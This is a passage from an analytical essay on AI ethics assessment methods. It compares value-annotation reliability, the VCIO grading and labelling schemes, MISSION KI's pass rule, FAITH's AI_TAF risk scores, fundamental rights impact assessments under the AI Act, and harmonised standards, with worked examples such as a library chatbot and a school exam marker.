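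Before that step, the annotators agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.486 for the 19 values. This means the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Alpha rose to 0.546 when the researchers merged the values into ten broader ones, still below the usual threshold of 0.667. These figures compare only overlapping passages that both annotators had marked, so they leave out disagreement about whether a passage expresses a value at all. That disagreement could be large, since 86% of Hebrew sentences in the finished dataset express a value but only 30% of French ones do, and the texts alone seem unlikely to explain the gap.

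The task was also difficult for programs. Kiesel and colleagues report a 2024 competition on these data in which the best program had an F1 score of 0.39 for recognising the 19 values. A standard language model trained as a baseline scored 0.24, and random guessing scored 0.06. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. For example, if 100 sentences express a value, a program that finds 39 of them and wrongly labels 61 others scores 0.39. The best program scored 0.63 for concern for nature and zero for humility, which is very rare in the data. Telling attained from constrained values was much easier, with a best score of 0.83 against 0.52 for guessing.

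Current models would probably do better. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) examines whether the broader groups of values in Schwartz's circle can help programs detect values in sentences. But any program trained on these data learns from labels that experts often disagreed about.

A program can misread many sentences and still give a fair overall picture if its mistakes cancel out. There is some evidence that they do. When Scharfbillig and colleagues applied the winning program to manifestos, green parties scored highest on concern for nature and conservative parties on tradition, as one would expect. But if the program always misses humility, those mistakes cannot cancel out. Results may also depend on the instrument, as Stecker and Hopp (2025) found for moral language, a related but distinct concept, in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail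 to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*.

Even a perfect program would have a more basic problem because journalists and politicians wrote the texts. Lake, Sneddon and Karl compared the values that experts had marked in 2,678 political texts with the personal values of 156,623 people in nationally representative samples. Security and power were the most prominent values in the texts. This pattern was very similar across languages but did not match people's own priorities. ValuesML can therefore show which values public debate appeals to, but it is a poor guide to what citizens care about, which is what the JRC wants to know.

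### Yurrita and colleagues' circle

Schwartz's circle also inspired a framework for assessing AI systems. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges eleven values from AI ethics documents so that neighbours share a motivation and opposite values are in tension. Conservation (privacy, security and performance) is opposite openness (transparency and explainability), and universalism (respect for public interest, fairness and non-discrimination) is opposite individual empowerment (contestability, human control and human agency). Privacy is next to security because both involve protecting sensitive information, and opposite explainability because explaining a decision can reveal data.

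The framework then breaks each value into criteria, which serve as assessment questions, and links the criteria to three kinds of evidence. A quantifiable indicator is a measurement. A process practice is something people do, or a mechanism they put in place, while building or running the system. A signifier is a document that shows people how they can use the system or respond to it.

| Value | Example of a criterion | Example of evidence |
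|---|---|---|
| Performance | Predictions are correct | Indicator: accuracy |
| Fairness | Errors are equally common in each group | Indicator: false positive and false negative rates by group |
| Privacy | People have consented to the use of their data | Signifier: a written declaration of consent |
| Human control | A person can review an automated decision | Process practice: giving staff the power to override it |
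| Contestability | People can argue against a decision | Signifier: a statement of who may contest it and who is accountable. Process practice: a way to record disagreement |

Most of the indicators fall under performance and fairness, so an assessor who accepted only numbers could say almost nothing about whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

Yurrita and colleagues also match the evidence to four groups: developers, auditors, experts in the field where the system is used, and the people it makes decisions about. Their example is a system that accepts or refuses life insurance applications using details such as the applicant's family medical history. Developers and auditors can use software that finds which changes in an applicant's data would have reversed a refusal. Doctors, insurance experts and applicants get plainer answers to questions such as "why?" and "why not?". Applicants can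 also use a privacy dashboard to see how the company uses their data. Some explanation methods compare an applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's medical details, so the team building the system has to weigh explainability against privacy.

The circle is useful as a prompt, but its layout is a hypothesis. Decades of surveys support Schwartz's circle, while Yurrita and colleagues built theirs from documents and say its validity has yet to be tested. Their circle also misses some tensions, such as the one between fairness and privacy. The two are not opposites on the circle, but checking whether a system is fair to ethnic minorities may require data on people's ethnicity. The four groups also leave out some people with a stake in the system, such as an applicant's sister whose cancer appears in the family history. She receives no decision but has an obvious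 interest in who sees that information.

### Does participation make a value map legitimate?

A value map, meaning a record of the values, criteria and evidence chosen for a system, could be well informed without being legitimate. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, draw on Amsterdam's experience with AI in city services and describe participation as a way for citizens to discuss values and trade-offs and tell policymakers their priorities. One can turn this into an argument about legitimacy with four premises:

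1. Evidence about a system does not settle how to interpret a value for it, so someone has to choose.
2. The choice affects people who do not make it.
3. People have a claim to a fair say in choices that affect them and that evidence does not settle.
4. Interviews, dialogues and similar methods can give them that say.

The conclusion is that involving the people affected makes a value map legitimate.

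The three privacy apps in the previous section support the first two premises, because their makers chose different conceptions of privacy and those choices affected patients. The third premise can hold for privacy even though nobody asks patients to vote on drug doses. Evidence can largely settle the right dose, but no trial could show that privacy means control rather than secrecy.

The conclusion is still too strong, because people can have a fair say and reach an unacceptable result. Every parent in the admissions case could attend a well-run meeting and the majority could still vote for the language rule, but people's rights limit what any meeting can approve. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that a map lacks some legitimacy if the people affected had no say in it.

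The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because power is rarely equal. The organisers choose the technology and the questions, and then decide whether to act on the answers. *Rejecting acceptance*, an analysis of two large public dialogues on self-driving vehicles, criticises the common assumption that greater awareness will lead people to accept a technology and then adopt it. Under that assumption, the public are users rather than citizens, and the technology is already fixed. Yurrita and colleagues' workflow carries a similar risk, because the project team selects values, criteria and evidence before identifying the stakeholders. Parents may also hesitate to criticise a head teacher who will decide on their child's place.

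Organisers can reduce these problems by appointing an independent chair, letting participants add values or reject the system altogether, and publishing a reply to each recommendation. *Rejecting acceptance* concludes that dialogue can change established ideas, provided policymakers are open to it. An assessor can look for signs of this openness, such as a requirement that changed after the dialogue.

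An evening meeting about school admissions would probably miss parents who work nights and parents who speak the national language poorly. The language rule would harm the second group's children. Inviting more people in the same way would not correct this bias. Text mining has similar gaps. ValuesML, for example, covers only seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Organisers can pay participants, provide interpreters or invite advocates, although an advocate may not share the views of the people they represent. At a minimum, organisers should record on the value map who was missing. Anti-discrimination law also helps, because it protects people whether or not they attended.

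The last objection is that elected legislators already decided when they passed the AI Act after years of debate, and that thirty people in a workshop have no mandate to change it. This is correct wherever the law is specific. For example, a school cannot use one of the banned systems that infer pupils' emotions, even if parents like the idea.

But legislators leave many choices open. The AI Act, for example, requires accuracy appropriate to a system's purpose but gives no figure for an admissions system. If the people affected do not help to make these choices, the company selling the system, which is also unelected, will usually make them. Parliamentarians themselves have asked for more public involvement. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), has invited national parliaments to use public debate more widely in their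 decisions and to consider requiring it when they assess new technologies.

In the admissions case, families could reasonably help choose between a lottery and priority for children who live nearby, if national law allows both. They would need to know who lives where, because if most families who speak another language at home live far from the school, ranking by distance could exclude many of the same children as the language rule.

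## Turning values into scores and grades

A value map doesn't show how well a system meets the values in it. A librarian choosing between two chatbots may want a grade she can read quickly, and a school deciding whether to buy an exam-marking system may need a pass or fail.

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a method for producing such grades. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation led the group, whose members included philosophers, computer scientists and engineers. The group calls its model VCIO, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A criterion is an aspect of a value, an indicator is a question about that aspect, and the observables are graded answers that an assessor can verify.

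### From a value to a graded answer

For the group, transparency means that people can explain and interpret a system, including its model and data. One path from this value down to the graded answers looks like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Observables, best to worst | 1. Full logs of all training and operating data, with version control. 2. Logs and version control kept by an intermediary, such as the data supplier. 3. No logs, but a summary of how the data is used. 4. No logs, control or documentation |

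If a company can show only a two-page summary of its data, it gets the third of four possible answers. An assessor can check this without having a view on what transparency is.

The people who wrote the scale, however, did have to judge which answers are better. For another indicator, an assessor finds out who can see information about the data and the model. The scale ranks "everyone" highest, followed by all the people directly affected, then trusted intermediaries such as regulators and researchers, then nobody. It is debatable whether publishing information to everyone is better than giving it only to those affected, since details of a data set can expose the people in it.

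Like van de Poel, the group accepts that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one. Its example is the phosphate level in a lake. People who drink the water want a low level, while fishers want a higher one because phosphate feeds the fish. They can agree on the reading and still disagree about whether it is good.

In the group's table for justice, one of the graded answers is close to impossible. The indicator is whether anyone has analysed the training data for bias, and the best answer is that demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity are all ensured. Demographic parity means that a system accepts the same share of each group. Equality of odds means that it accepts qualified people at the same rate in every group, and unqualified people at the same rate too. (Equality of opportunity is the part about qualified people.)

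Suppose 60% of applicants in one group and 30% in another are qualified for a course. A program accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so it satisfies equality of odds. But it accepts 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the first group and only 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of the second, which violates demographic parity. When the groups' qualification rates differ, a program can meet both standards only by accepting qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which makes it useless. The COMPAS dispute involved a similar conflict. A provider that claimed the top grade here would usually be wrong about its own system.

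The group described its tables as work in progress, too rough for direct use. It worried that checking only procedures would invite "fig leaf behaviour" by companies with large compliance departments, so it asked about both the technology and the organisation. But many of its indicators still concern reviews, records and contact points, and these have the same weakness as ALTAI's questions about procedures.

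### The ethics label and the risk matrix

The group proposed printing the results on a label like the energy efficiency label on fridges. The label would show a grade from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

Each value has many indicators, so someone has to combine their grades. One way is to average them, as schools do when a B in one maths test offsets a D in another and the pupil gets a C. Another is to set minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the overall rating whatever the salt level is. The group recommended minimums because it regards every indicator as a necessary condition. For example, a company's thorough search for bias in its system doesn't help anyone if the company leaves the bias it finds there.

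When grades have minimum requirements, a company has little reason to improve one indicator while another keeps the grade low. The group suggested adding a "+" to the grade for systems with several better answers. It also tentatively suggested that an independent assessor should assign grades A to D and the manufacturer itself should assign grades E to G.

A system would carry the same label wherever people used it. A program that predicts reoffending would have the same grades in a parole hearing as in planning support for someone leaving prison. Whether those grades are good enough depends on the use, which regulators would classify with a risk matrix that Krafft and Zweig published in 2019.

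The horizontal axis of the matrix is the intensity of potential harm, which includes effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and effects on society as a whole. The vertical axis is how far people depend on the decision. They depend on it less if a human makes the final choice, if they can switch to another system or avoid it, and if they can challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm would rank low on both axes when it picks clothing adverts and high on both when it controls access to medicines.

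| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating. The group expected most systems to be here |
| 1 | A way for outsiders to test the system without seeing inside it, and an explanation of its place in the decision |
| 2 | Disclosure of input data to an audience that the regulator chooses, and quality figures that others can recalculate |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to checking by experts |
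| 4 | No AI, as with autonomous weapons |

A regulator could then link the two tools, for instance by requiring at least a B for every value in class 2.

I doubt that this division of labour leaves enough room for context. The matrix can raise the grade that a hospital system needs for justice, but it can't change the justice questions themselves. For one of them, an assessor checks whether the provider avoids collecting proxies for sensitive data, meaning details that could be used to infer a person's sex or origin. That is sensible for a system that marks exams, but a diagnostic tool that needs such details would lose marks for collecting them.

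### Averages with exceptions

VDE turned the model into a published specification, VDE SPEC 90012, with experts from companies including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and BASF. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) covers five values. Fairness replaces justice and includes environmental sustainability.

The answers are more precise than in 2020. For the origin of data, an A requires structured datasheets with details of who collected the data, how they collected it and how they have handled it since. A system gets a B if some of these details are sparse, a C if there are notes but no structured datasheets, a D if there is only general information, and a G if there is nothing.

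The specification departs from the group's advice on combining grades. It converts the letters A to G into scores from 0 to 6, and the grade for a criterion is the rounded average of its indicators' scores. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, or a B.

Two kinds of indicator override the averaging. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. For example, a provider that can justify its claim that the data set contains no personal data gets an A for protecting personal data, whatever its other answers.

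These exceptions apply only up to the level of the criterion. The grade for a value is a plain average of its criteria, so good grades on some criteria can offset a bad one. Privacy has three criteria, one of which consists of a single question about whether the organisation complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The answer is worth either an A or a G. An organisation that broke the GDPR but got an A on the other two criteria would score (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C for privacy. This combination is unlikely, since the other criteria cover data protection and consent, but it is possible. Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave it to companies, users and public bodies to set minimum grades.

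### MISSION KI's pass rule

The most recent version of the model is a German standard for low-risk systems. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the partners in the MISSION KI project (KI is German for AI) presented it in Berlin in November 2025, together with an online testing portal. VDE wrote the standard with the consultancy PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two testing organisations. It is voluntary and intended mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. A company might use its test result in a bid for a public contract.

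The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes the standard in its catalogue of AI tools, which it does not vet. The OECD's *MISSION KI* page lists six quality dimensions, each with one or more criteria:

1. data quality, protection and governance
2. non-discrimination
3. transparency
4. human oversight and control
5. reliability
6. AI-specific cybersecurity

An assessment begins with a description of the system's purpose, components and setting. The company then carries out a protection-needs analysis, rating each criterion high, moderate or low according to how critical it is for this use. For a system that balances the load on a power grid, non-discrimination matters little, but operators and regulators must be able to see why electricity went where it did. Under set conditions, the company can declare some criteria not applicable, but it must always assess reliability.

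The company then works through a VCIO catalogue, grading each observable from A (strongest) to D (requirement not met) and recording its evidence. Finally, it compares each criterion's combined grade with the minimum for that criterion's protection need, which is an A when the need is high. The system passes only if every criterion reaches its minimum.

A pass means that the company's documented measures look appropriate for the needs it identified. It does not quantify the remaining risk. The result covers only the version assessed, and it lapses if the purpose changes, the developers significantly modify the system, or outside conditions shift, for example when people start asking a chatbot different kinds of questions.

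This improves on the 2020 label in one respect, because the company has to consider the system's use before it grades anything. The scope of the pass rule is less clear, because an older passage on the OECD page applies it to each of the six dimensions instead of each criterion. Under that version, a bad result on one criterion could be hidden in the grade for its dimension, as the GDPR answer could in VDE SPEC 90012.

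### A library chatbot under two rules

Suppose a public library buys a chatbot that answers questions about its services and suggests books. Readers ask it for books on debt, depression and divorce, so the assessment gives personal data a high protection need. The chatbot stores every conversation for a year with the reader's card number, so it gets a C for protecting personal data, though it does well on almost everything else.

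The table uses six of the standard's criteria. The grades and the minimums (B for a moderate need, C for a low one) are invented.

| Criterion | Protection need | Minimum | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and robustness | Moderate | B | A | Pass |
| Resistance to attacks | Moderate | B | B | Pass |
| Protection of personal data | High | A | C | Fail |
| Accessibility | Moderate | B | A | Pass |
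| External communication | Moderate | B | A | Pass |
| Human supervision | Low | C | A | Pass |

Under MISSION KI's rule the chatbot fails, because one criterion is below its minimum.

Suppose the library uses a weighted average instead. An A is worth 3 points, a B 2, a C 1 and a D 0. High needs have a weight of 3, moderate needs 2 and low needs 1, and the pass mark is 2, equivalent to a B. The chatbot's total is 6 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 6 + 3 = 28. Dividing by the total weight of 12 gives 2.33, so it passes. It would still pass with a D for personal data, at 25 / 12 = 2.08, even though a D means it doesn't meet the requirement at all.

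Averaging lets a gain on one value offset a loss on another. With these weights, a drop of one grade on personal data lowers the score by three points, and the provider can recover them by gaining one grade each on accessibility and human supervision. This might be reasonable if the same readers bore the loss and enjoyed the gain. But a clearer screen layout does not compensate a man whose wife learns from a leaked conversation that he has been reading about divorce.

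The library could give personal data more weight. For the chatbot's C to make it fail, that weight would have to be above 7, more than three times the weight of accessibility. Someone would have to justify that number, and a different chatbot might need a different one. The average also treats the step from A to B as equal to the step from B to C. But the letters only rank the answers, and a year of stored conversations may be far worse than a small gap in an otherwise sound deletion policy.

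Under MISSION KI's rule, no amount of accessibility can make up for inadequate data protection. This seems to me the better approach for serious risks to people's rights. But grades above the minimum don't affect the result, so a chatbot that barely reaches every minimum passes while this one fails. The rule is also poor for comparing a system that fails by one grade with one that fails by ten. And it may be impossible to satisfy when two criteria conflict. If traceability required the library to keep full conversations and data protection required it to delete them, no chatbot could get an A for both.

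The trade-offs also remain, but they move to the protection-needs analysis. If the library's supplier had rated the need to protect personal data as low, the same C would have been a pass. The supplier normally does this analysis itself, and it wants to sell the chatbot, so I would read the protection needs in a report before the grades.

The EU project THEMIS 5.0, which began in 2023, tried asking users to set the priorities. The technology company ATC built a conversational program for it called the Persona Analyser. ATC's *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* describes how the program asks users to rank fairness, accuracy and robustness, using everyday examples to explain the technical terms. ATC reports that people without technical training often struggle to understand the trade-offs, and that their answers can be biased. It adds that many assessment tools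 still handle generative AI poorly, a category that probably includes the library's chatbot.

### Risk scores that include the team

The EU's FAITH project, which began in 2024, grades threats to a system instead of the system's good qualities. Its framework is called AI_TAF, short for AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework. Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, argue that other frameworks overlook the people who build and run a system, and they add a score for those people to the calculation. An assessment has six phases, which the team repeats at each stage of the system's life:

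1. Define the scope. The assessor lists the system's parts, the team that owns each part and the protections already in place, and scores each team's maturity.
2. Identify threats and rate how often each one occurs, from 1 (once in ten years) to 5 (twice a year).
3. Rate the impact of each threat from 1 to 5, averaged over the relevant dimensions of trustworthiness, such as fairness and robustness.
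4. Rate vulnerability from 1 to 5, according to how many of the available protections are missing.
5. Calculate the risk.
6. Choose further protections, including training for the team.

The formula in phase five is R = T × V × I, where T is the threat level, V the vulnerability and I the impact. Scores up to 24 are low, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high and 76 to 125 very high.

The maturity score comes from a questionnaire about qualities such as responsibility, ethics, collaboration and technical skill. A risk manager rates how well each statement fits the team, and a weighted average puts the team on one of five levels: low, medium, substantial, high or very high. The risk drops one level, for example from very high to high, if the team is at medium or above, and rises one level if it is below medium. An organisation with good intelligence about likely attackers can also rate their sophistication.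 The final risk is then one level above the original if the attackers outrank the team, one level below if the team outranks the attackers, and unchanged if they are equal.

Considering the team's maturity when assessing risk is sensible, since a careless administrator can undo good engineering. But the threshold is surprisingly generous. Seralidou and colleagues define a medium team as one with "significant gaps" in its maturity, yet such a team still lowers the risk, and only a team at the bottom of the scale raises it.

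Their worked example is a customer service chatbot for a small online shop. Its only administrator has high maturity, but past attackers were very highly sophisticated, so every final risk should be one level above the original unless it is already at the top. The shop will deal with very high risks now, postpone high ones until next year and accept the rest. Five of the seven threats came out as follows:

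| Threat | T × V × I | Level in the example | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very high | Very high |
| Poisoned training data | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | Very high | Very high |
| Theft of the model through repeated queries | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Very high | Very high |
| Overloading with requests | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | Substantial |
| Bias inherited from training data | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Medium |

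In the row on model theft, the example labels a score of 32 very high, although it is medium on the framework's own scale. The shop would therefore act at once on a threat scoring 32 but accept one scoring 30. Some vulnerability ratings also change from one table to the next. With the earlier rating, poisoned data would score 60 instead of 80. A busy shop owner would probably make similar mistakes, since the method's designers made them with one simple chatbot.

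The treatment of bias worries me more, because correcting the arithmetic wouldn't fix it. The shop has none of the recommended protections against bias, and the example rates the impact as high. The example still accepts the risk, because it rates the threat's frequency as 1, meaning once in ten years. That scale suits break-ins, but a chatbot trained on biased data can treat customers unfairly every day. With a frequency of 5, the score would be 100, or very high. The same problem could arise for any value that a system harms steadily, without incidents that anyone would log.

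Phase three has the same problem as the library's average. If a threat has an impact of 5 on fairness and 1 on robustness, the average is 3, so severe unfairness looks moderate.

Multiplying the ratings can also hide differences between risks. A frequent nuisance (5 × 4 × 1) and a rare disaster (1 × 4 × 5) both score 20. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned against this in 2020, saying that no one should treat going out without an umbrella before a storm like the risk of a nuclear accident. Seralidou and colleagues recognise the problem and tell assessors to report the three ratings alongside the total. They call the scoring heuristic and say the total is only for ranking risks. They leave trials in real projects and comparisons with other frameworks to future work.

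### FAITH's tools and pilots

FAITH has built on this framework. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary on the EU's website for research results, covers the project from January 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, FAITH had defined more than 50 metrics and indicators of trustworthiness and developed several tools. TrustGuard is a checklist program that takes an assessor through the threats and risks, and TrustSense measures the maturity of teams. The AI Model Hub stores a "passport" for each model and data set, so that an auditor can trace where they came from.

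The project had also started seven pilots, in media, transport, education, healthcare, active ageing, wastewater management and underwater robotics. People from all seven had tried the tools in workshops and dry runs, and the project used their comments to make the tools easier to use.

The pilots' results do not seem to be public yet. In June 2026, HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the funding, still wrote in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) that the project's outcomes "will be tested" in the seven fields. The project publications listed on CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness* include papers on AI in education and on explanations for a Norwegian wastewater system, but none of the titles mentions an evaluation of the framework in the pilots. FAITH is due to run for four years, so the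 evidence may still come. For now, the main public example of AI_TAF in use is the hypothetical shop chatbot.

### Would another assessor give the same grade?

A grade is of little use if it depends on who assigned it. The simplest test would have two assessors independently grade the same system from the same documents, then compare their grades. The AI Ethics Impact Group, Hauschke and Hildebrandt, and Seralidou and colleagues report no such test of their methods. The OECD's page on MISSION KI does not mention one either, and it lists no use cases for the standard so far. According to CORDIS, FAITH's dry runs concerned requirements and ease of use.

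Assessors would probably agree much more on some questions than on others. Two assessors should rarely disagree about whether a structured datasheet exists. But in VDE SPEC 90012, a system gets an A if its intended users understand it with "no effort" and a B if they need "little effort", and an engineer and a librarian could easily disagree about which grade applies. Trained annotators in the ValuesML project agreed only moderately when they labelled the values in a sentence, and an AI system is more complicated than a sentence.

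Disagreement between assessors also affects the result more under some rules than others. Suppose a system must reach a minimum grade on each of six criteria and deserves exactly that grade on all of them. If an assessor has a one in ten chance of grading each criterion too low, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a pass is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the system would wrongly fail almost half the time. In the library's weighted average, grading accessibility one grade too low would lower the result by only 0.17 points. The strict rule protects people better when the grades are right, but it needs more reliable grades. In AI_TAF, a single point can matter as much. Ratings of 3, 4 and 4 give 48, which is medium, while raising the 3 to a 4 gives 64, which is high. The shop's attackers push every risk up one level, so this one-point change determines whether the shop accepts the risk or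 acts now.

The assessor's interests matter as well. MISSION KI allows companies to assess themselves, and outside validation is optional. Companies can also buy help from VDE, which offers in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) to prepare the protection-needs analysis with the customer, support the assessment throughout and document the results jointly. A small company may well need this help, and VDE knows the standard because it helped to write it. But if the library's supplier produced its report this way, the library would have the view of the seller and the seller's paid adviser. The library could ask someone with no stake in the sale to regrade a few criteria from the same evidence, starting with those that have a high protection need.

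## Fundamental rights assessments and technical standards

A grade depends on requirements that someone chose, often someone who works for the company selling the system. EU law has two other procedures for turning rights into requirements. Certain organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment to examine how an AI system could affect the people they use it on. Harmonised standards give the companies that build such systems a detailed way to meet the AI Act's requirements.

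### Who must assess what under Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use a high-risk system for one of the purposes in Annex III. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure are exempt. The duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

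A public school will have to assess how an AI exam marker affects fundamental rights before first using it, as will a public hospital with an emergency triage system. The hospital won't have to do this for its scan-reading software, because that software is high-risk under medical device law and not under Annex III. A newspaper won't have to do it for its news feed, which usually isn't high-risk. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other Annex III rules.

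The assessment has six elements. The school's answers here are invented.

| What the deployer must describe | A school's answer for an exam marker |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The marker proposes grades for end-of-year essays, and a teacher signs them off |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Two weeks each June, for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | 400 pupils, 60 of whom write in a second language |
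| The specific risks of harm to them | Lower marks for phrasing that is unusual but correct |
| Human oversight | Teachers re-mark every essay close to the pass mark |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including complaints | Pupils can ask for a re-mark, and the school suspends the marker if it makes too many errors |

The school must send the results to the authority that supervises AI products and update the assessment when something changes. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one done by the provider. If it has already assessed the risks to personal data under the GDPR, the new assessment adds to that one.

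The last row depends on how many errors are too many, but Article 27 sets no limit. It also doesn't define a level of risk at which the school would have to give up the system. A school could describe a serious risk honestly, list weak countermeasures and still have completed the form.

Pupils and parents have no right to take part in the assessment either. *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that the Act mentions involving stakeholders only in Recital 96. Recitals explain a law but don't impose duties. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, must supply a questionnaire for deployers, but had not done so when that proposal appeared.

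Many deployers will need help with these assessments. FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The interviews covered education as well as areas such as employment and policing, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). People who don't know how to do an assessment will be tempted to tick boxes. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, stresses this danger. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants assessments to continue throughout a system's life and to include harms to groups and to society.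 Such harms matter for the exam marker, because a slight bias might lower each second-language pupil's score by only a mark or two, yet noticeably reduce the number of these pupils who reach university.

### Mantelero's method

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has done much of the work of turning the duty to assess AI's impact on fundamental rights into a procedure. His latest version is for research projects funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, though the document's advice is not legally binding.

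The method has two stages. Researchers first plan the assessment, define its scope and identify which rights the project could affect. They then analyse each risk and decide how to manage it. The guidance includes one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the people who review their project, so someone with no stake in the project also reads every assessment. A school that follows only Article 27 has no such reader before it starts using the system, because it just notifies the authority.

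An earlier model shows how the analysis can work. Mantelero led the working group that developed it for data protection officers in Catalonia, according to his interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority. The model treats a risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people are exposed to it. Severity depends on how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to reverse. Assessors rate all four factors on a scale from low to very high, choose measures to reduce the risk, and then rate the remaining risk.

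Suppose the school rates the risk that the marker discriminates against second-language pupils. Tests suggest that undermarking is quite probable. A pupil could lose a university place because of a wrong grade, so the harm is grave, and it is hard to reverse once term has started. If teachers re-mark these pupils' essays before the results come out, a wrong final grade becomes less probable. A faster appeals process would leave that probability unchanged but make the harm easier to reverse. Because the school rates probability, gravity and reversibility separately, it can see what each measure would achieve.

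The model rates each right separately, so a good rating for privacy can't offset a poor one for discrimination, as it could in an average. It also handles continuous harm better than the FAITH project's AI_TAF, which treated a chatbot's bias as a rare event. But the exposure rating depends on which population the assessor uses. Only 15% of the school's pupils write in a second language, so exposure looks low across all pupils but very high among second-language pupils. The second population seems better for assessing discrimination, because using the first would give smaller groups less protection.

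Mantelero distinguishes a rights assessment from an ethics assessment. In an ethics assessment, reviewers ask whether a system fits the ethical values of the communities where people will use it. In a rights assessment, they ask whether it respects the rights and freedoms of the people it affects. One of his examples is a companion robot that may suggest values to children while talking to them. If nearly all the families in a village shared a religion, a robot that encouraged prayer might fit local values but could still interfere with the freedom of conscience of a child who did not share that religion. Both assessments are needed, because a system can also respect everyone's rights and still be a bad idea in a particular community. The EU's traditional ethics review for research did not focus specifically on fundamental rights.

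According to the guide by ECNL and the Danish institute, an organisation should involve people the system may affect, suitable proxies for them, and experts in fundamental rights when it judges how severe and likely a harm is. For the exam marker, a proxy might be a teacher of recently arrived pupils. These people would be most useful in the first stage, because the organisation can't rate a risk that nobody has identified.

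The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a similar but broader method, the human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment (HUDERIA), in November 2024. It is voluntary, and any public or private organisation can use it for any kind of AI system. Assessors first analyse the context to decide whether the system needs a full assessment. They then plan how to involve stakeholders, rate the possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and set out how to reduce them. A newspaper could therefore use HUDERIA to examine how its feed affects public debate, which Article 27 does not cover.

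### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

An impact assessment produces requirements for one system in one place. A company that sells exam-marking software to 2,000 schools also needs requirements for the product itself, and the AI Act states these in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Since 1985, legislators have deliberately limited much EU product law to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explains in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard from bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. For AI, their joint committee JTC 21 writes the draft. The national bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry and vote. The Commission then reviews the finished text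 and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

That reference gives the standard its legal effect. If a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider can point to a shared method that the Commission has already reviewed, instead of having to justify every part of its own.

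Providers do not have to use a harmonised standard, but those that do not must show in detail how they achieve the same level of protection, according to *Governing Through Standards* (Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas, 2024). Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier, so the choices in it can affect far more people than those in any single company's rulebook. These choices matter especially for AI systems that mark exams, whose providers assess their own conformity.

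In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A section is "normative" if a provider must follow it to comply with the standard, and "informative" otherwise.

### The path of EN 18286

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard for the AI Act to complete this process. A quality management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have one.

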